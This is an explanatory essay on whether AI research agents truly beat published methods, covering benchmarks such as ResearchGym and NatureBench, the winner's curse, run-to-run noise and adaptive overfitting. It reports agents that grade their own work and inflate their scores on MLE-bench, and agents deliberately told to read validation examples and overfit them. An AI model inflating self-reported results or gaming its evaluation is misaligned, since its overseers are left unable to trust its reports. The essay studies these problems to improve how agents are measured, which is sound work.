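The tasks in *ResearchGym* are closer to what a researcher faces when joining an existing project. *ResearchGym* uses five papers that won special recognition at major AI conferences in 2025, chosen to be recent so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each task gives the agent the paper's code without its new method, along with the data, the grader and the earlier methods that the paper improved on. The agent should first beat the best earlier method, the baseline, and then the paper's own method.

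The main agent ran on GPT-5, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run. It attempted each of the five tasks three times. One of the 15 runs beat the baseline, and it also beat the paper's method, which had earned a "spotlight" at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

That task was to explain which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction. It has two main metrics, both better when higher, and the win depends on how one combines them:

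| Metric | Baseline | Published method | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPD (A) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| CPD (Z) | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 |

The agent's method scored 27% above the published method on the first metric but 13% below it on the second, where it also trailed the baseline. Averaging the two ratios puts the agent 7% ahead, but someone who cared mainly about the second metric would have no reason to switch to its method. Still, the paper describes the agent's approach as novel and complementary to the published one, and credits the run's success to a good initial idea, careful records and small, targeted changes.

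On the other four tasks, the agent's best runs were often close to the published scores but still not useful. In continual learning, where a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the best run reached 80.4% accuracy. This was 91% of the paper's 88.0%, but below the 86.8% of the baseline code the agent started with. On the reinforcement learning task, its best score was 1,407, compared with 3,395 for the baseline and 4,102 for the published method.

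To find out whether the agent lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out, the builders gave it a short description of each paper's central idea. None of these runs beat the baseline either. On the reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the idea and planned around it, but its program never generated any of the artificial training data the method depends on.

This diagnosis differs from that of *NatureBench*, which attributes 45.1% of failures to a poor choice of method. *ResearchGym* offers more direct evidence because it gave the agent a good method, but that evidence comes from about one run per task with a single model. In the *NatureBench* reproduction test, Opus 4.6 did worse when it had to follow the paper. Both results suggest that knowing the right method is often not enough.

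Many of the practical failures were mundane. In one continual learning run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started a training job that crashed. The agent noticed that the log had stopped updating, but decided that the output was probably delayed and kept checking for more than eight hours.

### When the question has no score

All of these benchmarks specify what the agent should improve and how to measure it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test with no target score, which it calls a "shadow evaluation". The organisers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about characterising and controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8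 had six days and $3,000 in model fees to write a paper on each question, and the original authors then reviewed its papers.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help, which most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected. It also began with ideas similar to the authors', but it dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats and narrowed its claims instead of redesigning the study.

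A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. There were only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. The result therefore can't establish how often agents fail at open-ended research, but it is a reason not to treat a win rate on graded tasks as a measure of general research ability. The agent's worst decisions were about what to test and when to start again, and benchmark designers make many of those decisions in advance.

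### Short budgets and older models

One objection is that these benchmarks gave agents too little time. Anthropic's agents needed 800 hours and $18,000 for their best weak-to-strong result, while Opus 4.7 had four hours for each *NatureBench* task and cost about $22 per task. *NatureBench* attributes 24.4% of failures to insufficient time or computing. If every one of those runs had matched the published score when given more of either, the match rate across the ten models would have risen substantially, from 32% to about 49%. This explanation can account for at most that increase, and we don't know how many of the new matches would be clear wins.

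More time did not help in the other experiments. *ResearchGym* gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, and the results did not improve. Progress had usually stalled after about nine hours, and the agents spent much of the extra time retrying things. In the shadow evaluation, the agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. But Prime Intellect's agents kept improving their speedrun entries for days. That task can be scored quickly and precisely and starts from a working program, so an agent can much more easily use extra hours to run useful experiments.

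The 10% threshold also excludes some real achievements. Prime Intellect's agents beat the human speedrun record by 2%, which specialists would take seriously but *NatureBench* would count only as a match. In this argument, "rare" applies only to large improvements.

The age of the models is a better objection. Lupidi and colleagues used GPT-4o, o3-mini and several open models, and the ready-made models they stored for the agents to build on dated from 2021 or earlier. The main agent in *ResearchGym* used GPT-5, although later runs with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were also unreliable. The models in *NatureBench* are newer, and in all four cases where its builders tested two successive versions, the later one did considerably better:

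| Models | Clear wins | Matches or better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 12.2% to 17.8% | 36.7% to 47.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 8.9% to 14.4% | 27.8% to 44.4% |
| GLM-5.1 to 5.2 | 7.8% to 15.6% | 28.9% to 41.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 to M3 | 1.1% to 11.1% | 13.3% to 33.3% |

One pair could differ by chance, but four pairs differing this much in the same direction probably reflect real progress. These models all predate Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was far ahead of GPT-5.5 in Prime Intellect's August speedrun, so the 17.8% figure from June 2026 may already be too low for the best agents. Still, Opus 4.7 did not get a clear win on 74 of the 90 tasks, so the rate would have to rise a long way before clear wins became the norm.

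## The case that a higher score proves little by itself

A third group of researchers questions the scores themselves, which the first two groups mostly accept. Every score contains some luck, so an agent that tries many programs and keeps the highest scorer tends to keep a lucky one. Statisticians call the resulting upward bias the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

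### Why the best of many attempts looks better than it is

A measured score has two parts:

measured score = true quality + noise

A program's score is its true quality, meaning the average it would get over endless reruns and fresh test examples, plus noise. The noise averages out to zero, so if a researcher picks a program in advance and tests it once, the score is right on average. If the researcher instead tests many programs and picks the highest scorer, its score tends to be too high, because luck as well as quality can put a program first.

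Suppose an agent writes 16 equally good programs. One will still score highest, purely by luck. If the noise in the scores follows a bell curve, the top program's expected lead over the average depends only on the number of programs and the standard deviation of the noise, which measures how widely scores scatter. The expected lead is 1.03 standard deviations for 4 programs, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.5 for 100. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the top program of the 16 can be expected to score almost 1.8 points above the average.

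Usually the programs differ in quality too. Call the standard deviation of their true quality s, the standard deviation of the noise e, and the expected highest draw κ. On average, the top scorer's lead over the average program is:

apparent lead = κ × √(s² + e²)

true lead = apparent lead × s² / (s² + e²)

The fraction s² / (s² + e²), called the shrinkage factor, is the share of the lead that will remain on a fresh test. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit, and Hu and Tang apply it to agents that improve themselves.

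If the noise is 1 point and the true spread is 0.5, the shrinkage factor is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2:

| Programs tried | Apparent lead (points) | True lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 0.56 |

The best of 16 candidate programs appears to be about 2.0 points better than the average candidate, but its true lead is about 0.4 points. Trying more programs increases both leads, but the apparent one grows five times as fast.

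Repeating each test helps the agent pick a better program and makes the winner's measured lead less exaggerated. If the agent runs each of the 16 programs four times and averages the scores, the noise falls to 0.5 and the shrinkage factor rises to 0.5. The winner then appears 1.25 points ahead and is truly 0.62 ahead. Using the same 64 runs to test 64 different programs once each would give a true lead of only about 0.52. Repeats matter less when programs differ a lot. With a true spread of 2 points and noise of 1, four-fifths of the winner's lead is real even without repeats.

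An agent in a loop usually compares each new program with its current best, which adds another kind of luck. It compares all the candidates in a round with that same program on the same examples. If the current best happens to do badly on those examples, every candidate looks like an improvement. Hu and Tang's model includes this shared error, which affects how large the gain appears but not which candidate ranks first.

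The loop also keeps only changes that look like gains. Suppose a change makes a program 1 point worse, and the noise in the comparison is 1 point. The change will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average about 0.5 points. If an agent tries four such changes per round, with independent errors, at least one will look like an improvement in about half the rounds. After 20 rounds, its log would show about ten gains, but the program would be about 10 points worse. Hu and Tang prove that a loop will drift downwards like this if every change is equally harmful and each round uses fresh test examples.

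### Hu and Tang's experiments

Hu and Tang tested how far this happens in practice by running loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions for a task. The three tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The model starts from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each round it sees four mistakes and writes four new versions of the instructions. The basic "greedy" loop keeps the best of the four if it scores higher than the current instructions on a small selection set, which stays the same in every round. The held-out score comes from 600 other items that the loop never sees.

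Smaller selection sets make each comparison noisier. Only items where the two sets of instructions give different results affect the difference. The noise is √(v/n), where n is the number of items and v is the variance per item, which was roughly 0.03 to 0.2 in these runs. If v is 0.1, the noise is 7.9 points with 16 items and 2.0 points with 256.

In a first set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instructions they were meant to replace. With 16 selection items, 1% to 51% of the winning candidate's apparent lead over its round's average was real, depending on the setting. The shrinkage formula predicted that share with an average error of 0.06, and a version that used the actual distribution of effects, which included some disastrous rewrites, had an error of 0.03. This is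 strong evidence that the formula describes a single choice well.

They then wrote down five hypotheses and tested them in 336 new runs, covering four combinations of model and task. The clearest result was the one given in the first section: inflation was far lower with 256 selection items (1 to 5 points) than with 16 (13 to 20). The reduction was about 15 points in three of the four combinations. On Banking77 it was 10.5 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. The other four hypotheses did less well:

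| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger selection set produces larger real gains | Yes on TREC, where the smaller model's gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points; no on GSM8K |
| Selecting on 16 items makes the model worse on Banking77 | Not confirmed: an average loss of 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7 |
| A threshold based on earlier pilot runs beats greedy acceptance | No: 2.1 points worse, with a standard error of 1.1 |
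| Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half beats greedy acceptance | No: 1.6 points worse, with a standard error of 1.2 |

The Banking77 loops' selection scores rose by 12.5 points even though the loops made no real progress, so someone reading only a loop's log would have seen steady improvement.

The stricter rules didn't help in the last two results, partly because they rejected good changes as well as lucky ones. Using a conventional significance test at the 5% level lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 points with the larger one.

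Hu and Tang suggest another reason, which they call lock-in. When a loop reuses its selection set, a lucky program keeps its inflated score, which becomes the threshold later candidates have to beat, even in a greedy loop. Changes accepted against a program that had already won a round overstated their gain by 5.2 points with 16 items, compared with 9.7 predicted for a fresh set. This fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate lock-in as the cause. A high threshold may also block real improvements.

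A separate experiment in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Over 30 runs, the simple rule of keeping the best-scoring candidate produced a real gain of 7.04 points, while a very strict correction for repeated testing produced 2.35. The paper's own rule produced 7.02 with far fewer mistakes. In three of the runs, the simple rule accepted 35 changes, six of them false improvements, while the paper's rule accepted ten, all of them real.

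The winner's curse therefore seems to distort an agent's reported progress more than it harms the search. A greedy loop can find a good program even when its score is misleading. On TREC, loops that selected on 16 items really improved by about 14 points, though their final scores were badly inflated.

The problem gets worse when there is little left to gain. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from instructions that already worked well. With 16 selection items, the loops reported gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77. With 256 items, they reported gains of 5.4 and 3.3 points, while held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8. This matters for claims about published results because an agent trying to beat a strong method usually starts with most of the easy improvements already made.

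GEPA, an existing program for optimising instructions, showed the same pattern. With 16 validation items, its gain on TREC was 38.8 points when measured by its internal scores, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the internal gain was 18.8 points and the real one 1.2. The paper that introduced GEPA reported results on separate test data, not these internal scores.

As a final check, Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items that had not been used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too large to confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points, which they estimate would take a few hundred items.

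All of these loops rewrote short instructions rather than writing research code, and few research tasks select on as few as 16 examples. With thousands of examples, the choice of test items adds much less noise, which is probably one reason Bertran and colleagues found that validation and held-out scores stayed close. But a large test set doesn't remove the randomness in training a model or in the agent's work.

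### Three ways to repeat an experiment

Researchers can measure that remaining noise by repeating the work, and the answer depends on how much of the work they repeat.

| What the researcher repeats | What can change | What the spread tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| The same program with another seed | Initial weights, order of examples | How far one score for this program can be trusted |
| The same idea in newly written code | The program as well | How much of a result belongs to the idea |
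| The whole agent run | The ideas as well | What to expect from running the agent again |

### The same program run again

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study how to pay people and AI agents who take turns improving a shared program. To find out how often luck would earn a payment, they trained a small language model and scored it in bits per byte, a measure of how well it predicts text. They then made a second version that differed only in the name of a variable. In 20 comparisons between single runs of the two versions, the one with this useless change scored better 8 times. The expected rate is about half, since each version is equally likely to score better by chance.

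Across Zanolini and Le's training programs, the pooled standard deviation of a single run was 37.9 thousandths of a bit per byte. A useless change that wins a comparison with one run on each side would therefore appear to gain 42.8 thousandths on average. Requiring three runs on each side and a lead of 30.9 thousandths would still let 16% of useless changes through. An agent that tried ten useless changes would then have about an 82% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the tries are independent. In a simulated contest, Zanolini and Le added up the gains measured in the runs that decided acceptance and got 6,974 thousandths, while the true improvement was 3,194.

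The noise in their programs also ranged from 11.1 to 111.9 thousandths. If two programs are equally good on average, the noisier one is more likely to produce the highest score over several tries. An agent that keeps whatever scored highest will therefore tend to favour unstable methods, even if it isn't trying to exploit chance.

Rerunning unchanged code, called a null run, directly measures how large a difference chance can produce. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports null runs on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Five runs of one unchanged system scored 27.8, 32.2, 32.4, 33.5 and 34.4. Over 27 runs of nine configurations, the standard deviation within a configuration was 1.94 points. On that estimate, the best score from four runs of an unchanged system would be about 2 points above the system's average.

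A single null run isn't enough, though. *Phantom Gains* (2026) checks claims of self-improvement against models that had not changed. In one comparison of an unchanged model with itself, a statistic meant to detect improvement was zero, as it should be, but over 110 such comparisons it averaged 0.058. A researcher who had stopped after the first comparison would have set the threshold for improvement too low. In the same paper, adding two training seeds to a comparison between methods reversed the result obtained with one seed.

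### The same idea in different code

Ning and colleagues measured how much a result depends on the way the program was written, which rerunning the same program with new seeds can't show. They gave agents a fixed, short description of each idea and had them program it repeatedly. One set-up allowed only four model calls and two repairs, while the other gave the agent a freer coding session. In total, the agents made 3,048 attempts on 31 classification tasks.

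In the main follow-up, accuracy varied across different programs for the same idea with a standard deviation of about 1 point (1.17 in the restricted set-up and 0.98 in the freer one). Seeds mattered much less, with between 69% and 83% of the programs getting exactly the same accuracy on all three. A researcher who tested one program with several seeds would usually have concluded that the result was very stable and missed most of the variation between implementations.

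Some of that variation comes from small test sets. In an example that Ning and colleagues chose as typical, 12 programs for one idea scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on 160 test items, a difference of two correct answers. But among programs for the same idea, those that did better on one portion of the data also tended to do better on another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. So a good part of the difference between programs is real, and choosing the best one is useful, but its score is a poor guide to how well the idea will work in someone else's code.

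The paper's selection scores, combined with the results in the first section, show how the gains shrink. In the freer set-up, the winning programs beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on the data used to choose them. On new data, the same programs led by 0.80, and new programs for the same ideas led by 0.35. In the restricted set-up, the three leads were roughly 0.7, 0.48 and 0.10. The first drop in each set-up also reflects a change in the amount of training data, so selection luck may not explain all of it.

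The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. The median loss from reprogramming an idea was only about 0.03 points in one set-up and 0.02 in the other. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that another model judged faithful to the idea, removing a single task cut the average loss in the freer set-up from 0.33 points to 0.01. Their main tests found no clear difference in the quality of choices between judging an idea by several programs and judging it by one, or between using the average score of several programs and using the best. The experiment is good evidence that different programs for one idea can score differently, but weaker evidence that the loss is usually large.

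### The same agent starting over

The most thorough measurement of whole agent runs is *Identical Runs, Different Results*, by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026). They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether an American flight will leave at least 15 minutes late and asked them to improve it. The score is AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above one that left on time. The final score comes from a million flights that no agent saw, enough that the choice of flights adds an error of only about 0.0005.

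Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and language model 52 times each, with the same data, prompt and computing budget. The standard deviation within a typical combination was 0.0107 AUC, and the spread between the six combinations' averages was 0.0095, so rerunning the same system typically changed the result more than switching to a different one. When they compared two agents on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that settling the differences they saw would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

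Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth of the spread between runs. Almost all of that spread therefore came from differences in the quality of the programs the agents wrote.

Three runs can't show which agent is better, but they can help someone who just wants a good program. The scores contained very little noise, so the best-scoring run really was better. Choosing the best of three by its score on a separate evaluation set raised the final AUC by 0.0081. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread and there were no selection noise, the gain would be about 0.0091, so little of the benefit was lost to the winner's curse.

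The held-out flights came from the same year as the evaluation set. On flights from the following year, the programs' improvement over the starting code was only a third as large. A clean held-out score guards against lucky selection, but it doesn't show that a gain will last when the conditions behind the data change.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite work by Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), who ran six agent configurations ten times each on 500 software repair problems. The same configuration's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. They estimate that detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs, and detecting 1 point takes about 36.

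*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can make software run faster, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the agent and how much from the grader. The grader judged the finished programs from three runs each of GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview two more times, with the programs unchanged. The repeated judgments suggest that the grader adds an uncertainty of about 1.5 points to a single run's score, and ten submissions switched between correct and incorrect. The standard deviation between independent runs was 2.5 points for one agent and 4.4 for the other. The paper attributes about a third of the variance between runs to the grader and the rest to the agent's search, but with only three runs per agent, that split is at best a rough guess.

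### Comparing the noise with the margin

Noise matters more when the claimed improvement is small, and some published improvements are so small that noise can hide them. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines three benchmarks that ask agents to speed up software and supply a reference solution for each task. It reports repeated timings of the reference solutions on different machines. On one benchmark, SWE-Perf, the median solution reduced running time by 0.03%. All three benchmarks included reference solutions that ran slower than the original program in at least one replay. An agent may beat such a reference only because its solution was timed when the machine was less busy.

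Other margins are harder to judge without knowing how much results vary between runs. *Aster* (2026) reports that its agent cut the record in the timed version of the nanoGPT speedrun from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, an improvement of 1.6%. Two earlier AI systems had contributed speedups of 0.9% and 1.3%. To use invented figures, if reruns of the same code typically varied by 0.2 seconds, a lead of 1.6 seconds would be overwhelming, but if they varied by a full second, the difference between two single runs would typically vary by 1.4 seconds, and the lead would be unconvincing. According to Zanolini and Le, entrants in the speedrun also decide how many runs to make and which logs to post, so a reader needs to know about any unposted runs.

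The published score may be lucky too, because the researchers probably tried several versions of their method and reported the one that did best. An agent that falls slightly short of that score may therefore have an equally good method. Noise can also hide real progress. If a change truly gains 1 point and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point, the change will look harmful about 16% of the time.

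But many differences are much larger than the noise. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), agents write physics simulations for graphics processors. Over three runs, Opus produced correct programs with at least half the speed of the reference on 64% to 66% of tasks, while GPT did so on 38% to 42%. Three runs are more than enough on these tasks when the worst Opus run is 22 points ahead of the best GPT run. Choosing each task's best run by its speed on public inputs instead of hidden ones barely changed the scores.

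Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the largest gains that agents have reported. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, compared with 0.23 for the human baseline. If the agents had tried 1,000 methods that were all no better than the baseline, the noise in a single score would have needed a standard deviation of about 0.23 to produce that result, which is as large as the baseline score itself. Several different methods also scored above 0.6. The winner's curse could explain some of the 0.97, but very unlikely most of the lead. However, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and these agents could use each score to decide what to try next.

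## Whether long iteration overfits the evaluation data

An agent reads each score before it decides what to try next, so its later programs can come to fit the quirks of the examples used for scoring. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it could add to selection luck. As the scores the agent sees keep rising, scores on fresh examples should also rise if the programs are getting better at the task, but level off or fall if they are overfitting.

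### How large the error could be

Take one model, chosen in advance, and measure its accuracy on n examples. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured accuracy is wrong by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For k models chosen in advance, the chance that at least one score is that wrong is at most k times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives:

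ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

The error grows roughly like √(log k / n), so it rises slowly as k increases. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 models and δ at 0.05, the full formula gives 0.023, so there is a 95% chance that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values. A million models would raise this margin only to 3.0 points.

The calculation fails if earlier scores influenced the choice of later models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that statistical theory usually assumes people fix their analyses before they see the data, but in practice they reuse data and let one result suggest the next analysis. With k models and n examples, the error can then grow like √(k/n), which is about 0.3 for the same 1,000 models and 10,000 examples.

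A simple attack shows how. Suppose the correct answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions are coin flips, so no method can really do better than 50%. A program submits 1,000 random answer sheets, and the best scores about 51.6% by luck. But the program can also reverse every sheet that scored below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote across all the sheets. Each sheet is now right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote combines these small advantages. It will score about 60% on these questions but still 50% on new ones. Four times as many sheets would roughly double the gain above 50%, as √(k/n) predicts.

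This is a worst case because the attack uses every score to extract information about the answers, while ordinary agents use scores less directly. An agent's successive programs also tend to make the same predictions on most examples, unlike random answer sheets. Bertran and colleagues cite proofs that such similarity reduces the possible error, and other work showing that the attack gets harder when each question has many possible answers.

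A grader can also limit overfitting by controlling the feedback it gives. Dwork and colleagues proved that there is a way to keep the estimates accurate even when the number of adaptive questions is exponential in n. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a practical scheme for machine learning contests. It updates the best score only when a new model beats it, and it rounds the score before releasing it. Bertran and colleagues used a stricter version, telling their agents only "improved" or "not improved".

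The Ladder works because it leaves few possible histories. With yes-or-no feedback, an agent's final model depends on the evaluation data only through the string of replies it received. After 1,000 attempts there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and putting that number into the formula in place of k produces the √(k/n) growth. But if only 20 attempts count as improvements, as in Karpathy's run of 700 experiments, far fewer strings are possible. For 10,000 examples and 1,000 attempts, the formula gives:

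| How the agent arrives at a model | Possible models | Largest error, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picks from 1,000 models fixed in advance | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| Gets yes-or-no feedback, with 20 improvements | About 10⁴⁰ | 7 points |
| Gets yes-or-no feedback, with any number of improvements | About 10³⁰¹ | 19 points |

These are upper limits, and the actual error may be much smaller. The theory is therefore consistent with both views, and only experiments can show how agents behave in practice.

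### A 15-point gap on Kaggle tasks

The largest reported effect comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past contests on the machine learning site Kaggle. An agent's percentile rank is roughly the percentage of human entries it would have beaten. Earlier researchers found that agents often pick the wrong attempt to submit. Choosing the attempt by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points.

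Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this gap to two causes. Agents that report their own scores can inflate them, and agents use the same validation data both to guide the search and to choose the final submission. They add that noise makes the gap worse. For example, a bug may produce a perfect score, or an agent may split the data differently for each attempt and keep a poor program because it got an easy split.

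Their remedy adds two safeguards to the three-way split of labelled data described in the first section. The system splits the data once and uses the same split for every attempt, and it runs each program in a separate container so the agent can't grade itself. To measure the effect, they removed the split and both safeguards and let agents report scores from their own splits. The table shows percentile ranks averaged over 30 contests, with standard errors of about 4 points.

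| Search time | Hidden, fixed evaluation | Agents evaluate themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

(The paper's text puts the last two differences at 13.0 and 18.4, which doesn't match its own results table, but the effect is large either way.)

Unreliable scores from the start explain the difference between the agents that evaluated themselves and the others better than overfitting from long iteration does. Most of the difference was already there after three hours, and its growth between three and 72 hours is well within the margin of error. If long iteration were the main cause, the difference should have started small and grown. The agents that evaluated themselves did stop making progress after the first day, which looks like overfitting.

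Hambardzumyan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. In their repaired system, test performance kept rising for all 72 hours, even when they chose the final program using the data that had guided the search. Choosing it with data held out from the search made little difference. They conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not memorised data, though they expect that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power. The experiment can't show which part of the repair helped most, because they added and removed all the parts together.

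On AIRS-Bench, the same system beat the published score on six of the 20 tasks, compared with four for the older agents that Lupidi and colleagues tested. The system's newer language model probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Independent attempts had the largest gap

A second study of MLE-bench, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), compared several ways of organising the search. It gave the same language model, GLM-5.2, 24 hours on each of 29 tasks. It measured a "selection gap", the percentile of the attempt that did best on the test minus the percentile of the attempt with the best validation score.

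A selection gap differs from inflation, which compares two scores for the same attempt. The gap can't be negative, and some of it is unavoidable because an agent without access to the test can't know which attempt will happen to score best on it.

| Search method | Chosen attempt | Best on the test | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Tree search that balances new and proven ideas | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
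| Always build on the best attempt | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Always build on the latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

The gap was largest for the independent attempts, which never used an earlier score, and smallest for the continuous session, in which the agent worked on one line of programs all day. If adaptive overfitting caused the gap, we would expect the opposite order.

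Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on whether the validation scores are comparable. In a single session, the agent usually keeps the same validation data throughout. Independent attempts each make their own split, so one may score higher because its validation examples were easier. If this is right, the gap should grow with the number of different splits rather than the number of attempts, but they didn't test this. Another of their results fits only partly. On 14 tasks, the gap rose from 2.8 points for one session to 4.0 for three separate sessions, as this explanation predicts. But it rose to 9.7 when the three sessions could message each other, and it's not obvious why messages would make their scores less comparable.

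They also tested hidden validation directly, using independent attempts with 12 hours in total. The selection gap fell from 5.4 points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.4) to 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9), a difference that could easily be chance. The chosen attempts scored slightly worse with hidden validation, at 61.6 compared with 62.6. Hiding data leaves less for training, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

A smaller gap between the best attempt and the chosen one isn't always an improvement. When every attempt started from a shared baseline program with a common validation set-up, the gap fell to 2.0, mostly because the best attempt dropped from 68.0 to 63.3. The chosen attempt also fell slightly, to 61.2.

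These results seem to conflict with the 15-point benefit that Hambardzumyan and colleagues found. They probably differ because a misleading score did less harm here. With independent attempts, it could affect only the final choice. In an evolutionary search, the agent also builds its next programs on whatever scored well, so one false score can misdirect hours of work.

### A score that stopped tracking the real task

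Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports a search that went wrong. Agents wrote programs to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. They optimised the programs for AUC, the ranking measure also used in the flight-delay study, on 15 synthetic datasets. Smith then scored 256 saved programs on 53 real genomic datasets that the runs had not used.

In one run, an early program scored 0.816 on the real data and a mid-run program scored 0.844. A late program, which the agent had heavily optimised for the synthetic score, scored only 0.699. This was the steepest fall in the study, so it doesn't show what usually happens. In another set-up, the agent saw little more than the problem and its last attempt, and one of its runs reached 0.999 on the synthetic data. The best program from that set-up scored 0.874 on the real data, about the same as the best program written in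 a single attempt without feedback (0.876).

The late program clearly overfitted, but the cause could be the use of synthetic data rather than the repeated use of the same 15 datasets. Synthetic DNA may have regularities that real DNA lacks, and a program that exploits them could do well on new synthetic datasets and still fail on real ones. A test on new synthetic data would have separated the two explanations, but Smith didn't report one. Smith did find that picking single-attempt programs by their synthetic score caused the same failure, so it can happen without iteration.

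An earlier search in the same project suggests that the kind of data is the cause. The agent got feedback from 15 real datasets, chosen because they were its weakest cases, and went through about 64 scored versions. The resulting program beat STREME, a widely used tool, by 0.039 AUC across 132 datasets. When Smith removed the 15 development datasets, the lead on the other 117 was 0.040, so including them had not measurably inflated the lead. This is only one search, but it found a real improvement with as few datasets as the later runs used.

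### Recipes short enough to write on a card

Bertran and colleagues suggest that long searches might overfit so little because the agent's final method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a number of layers, an optimizer and a batch size. Even if the agent has seen hundreds of scores, a list that short can't contain much information about particular validation examples.

The test for overfitting limited how much information about the method could pass from one agent to another. One agent, the explorer, searched for up to several hundred iterations with full validation scores. A second agent read the record of the search and summarised the method in at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. A third agent received only this summary, the training data and some starter code, so it couldn't see the validation set or the explorer's program.

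At 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score, the third agent came within 5% of that score or beat it. The three failures were on two image datasets, where the summary left out necessary details. Without any summary, the third agent only did as well as the explorer's first attempt, so it was using the summary and not just what it already knew. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 changes to the default settings, and a 16-token summary was enough to preserve the result. An eight-token summary left out the batch size and two other settings, and performance fell sharply.

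The formal guarantee behind this test is weaker than the results. It counts every string of tokens as a possible method. With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 (an assumed figure) and 5,000 validation examples, the formula allows an error of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose, since most strings of tokens aren't sensible recipes. The guarantee also covers only the third agent's model, not the explorer's.

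The yes-or-no feedback experiment gives a much tighter guarantee. On five classification datasets, with at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the 95% margins of error ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. This is strong evidence that short searches overfit little, but some agents make hundreds or thousands of attempts.

Bertran and colleagues also checked whether their summary test could detect overfitting. They told agents to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and let them read the validation examples. On some tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Agents working from summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the score in all 38 cases, and in six of the other 64. The test is therefore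 good at catching blatant overfitting, but these results don't show how well it would catch a false gain of 1 or 2 points.

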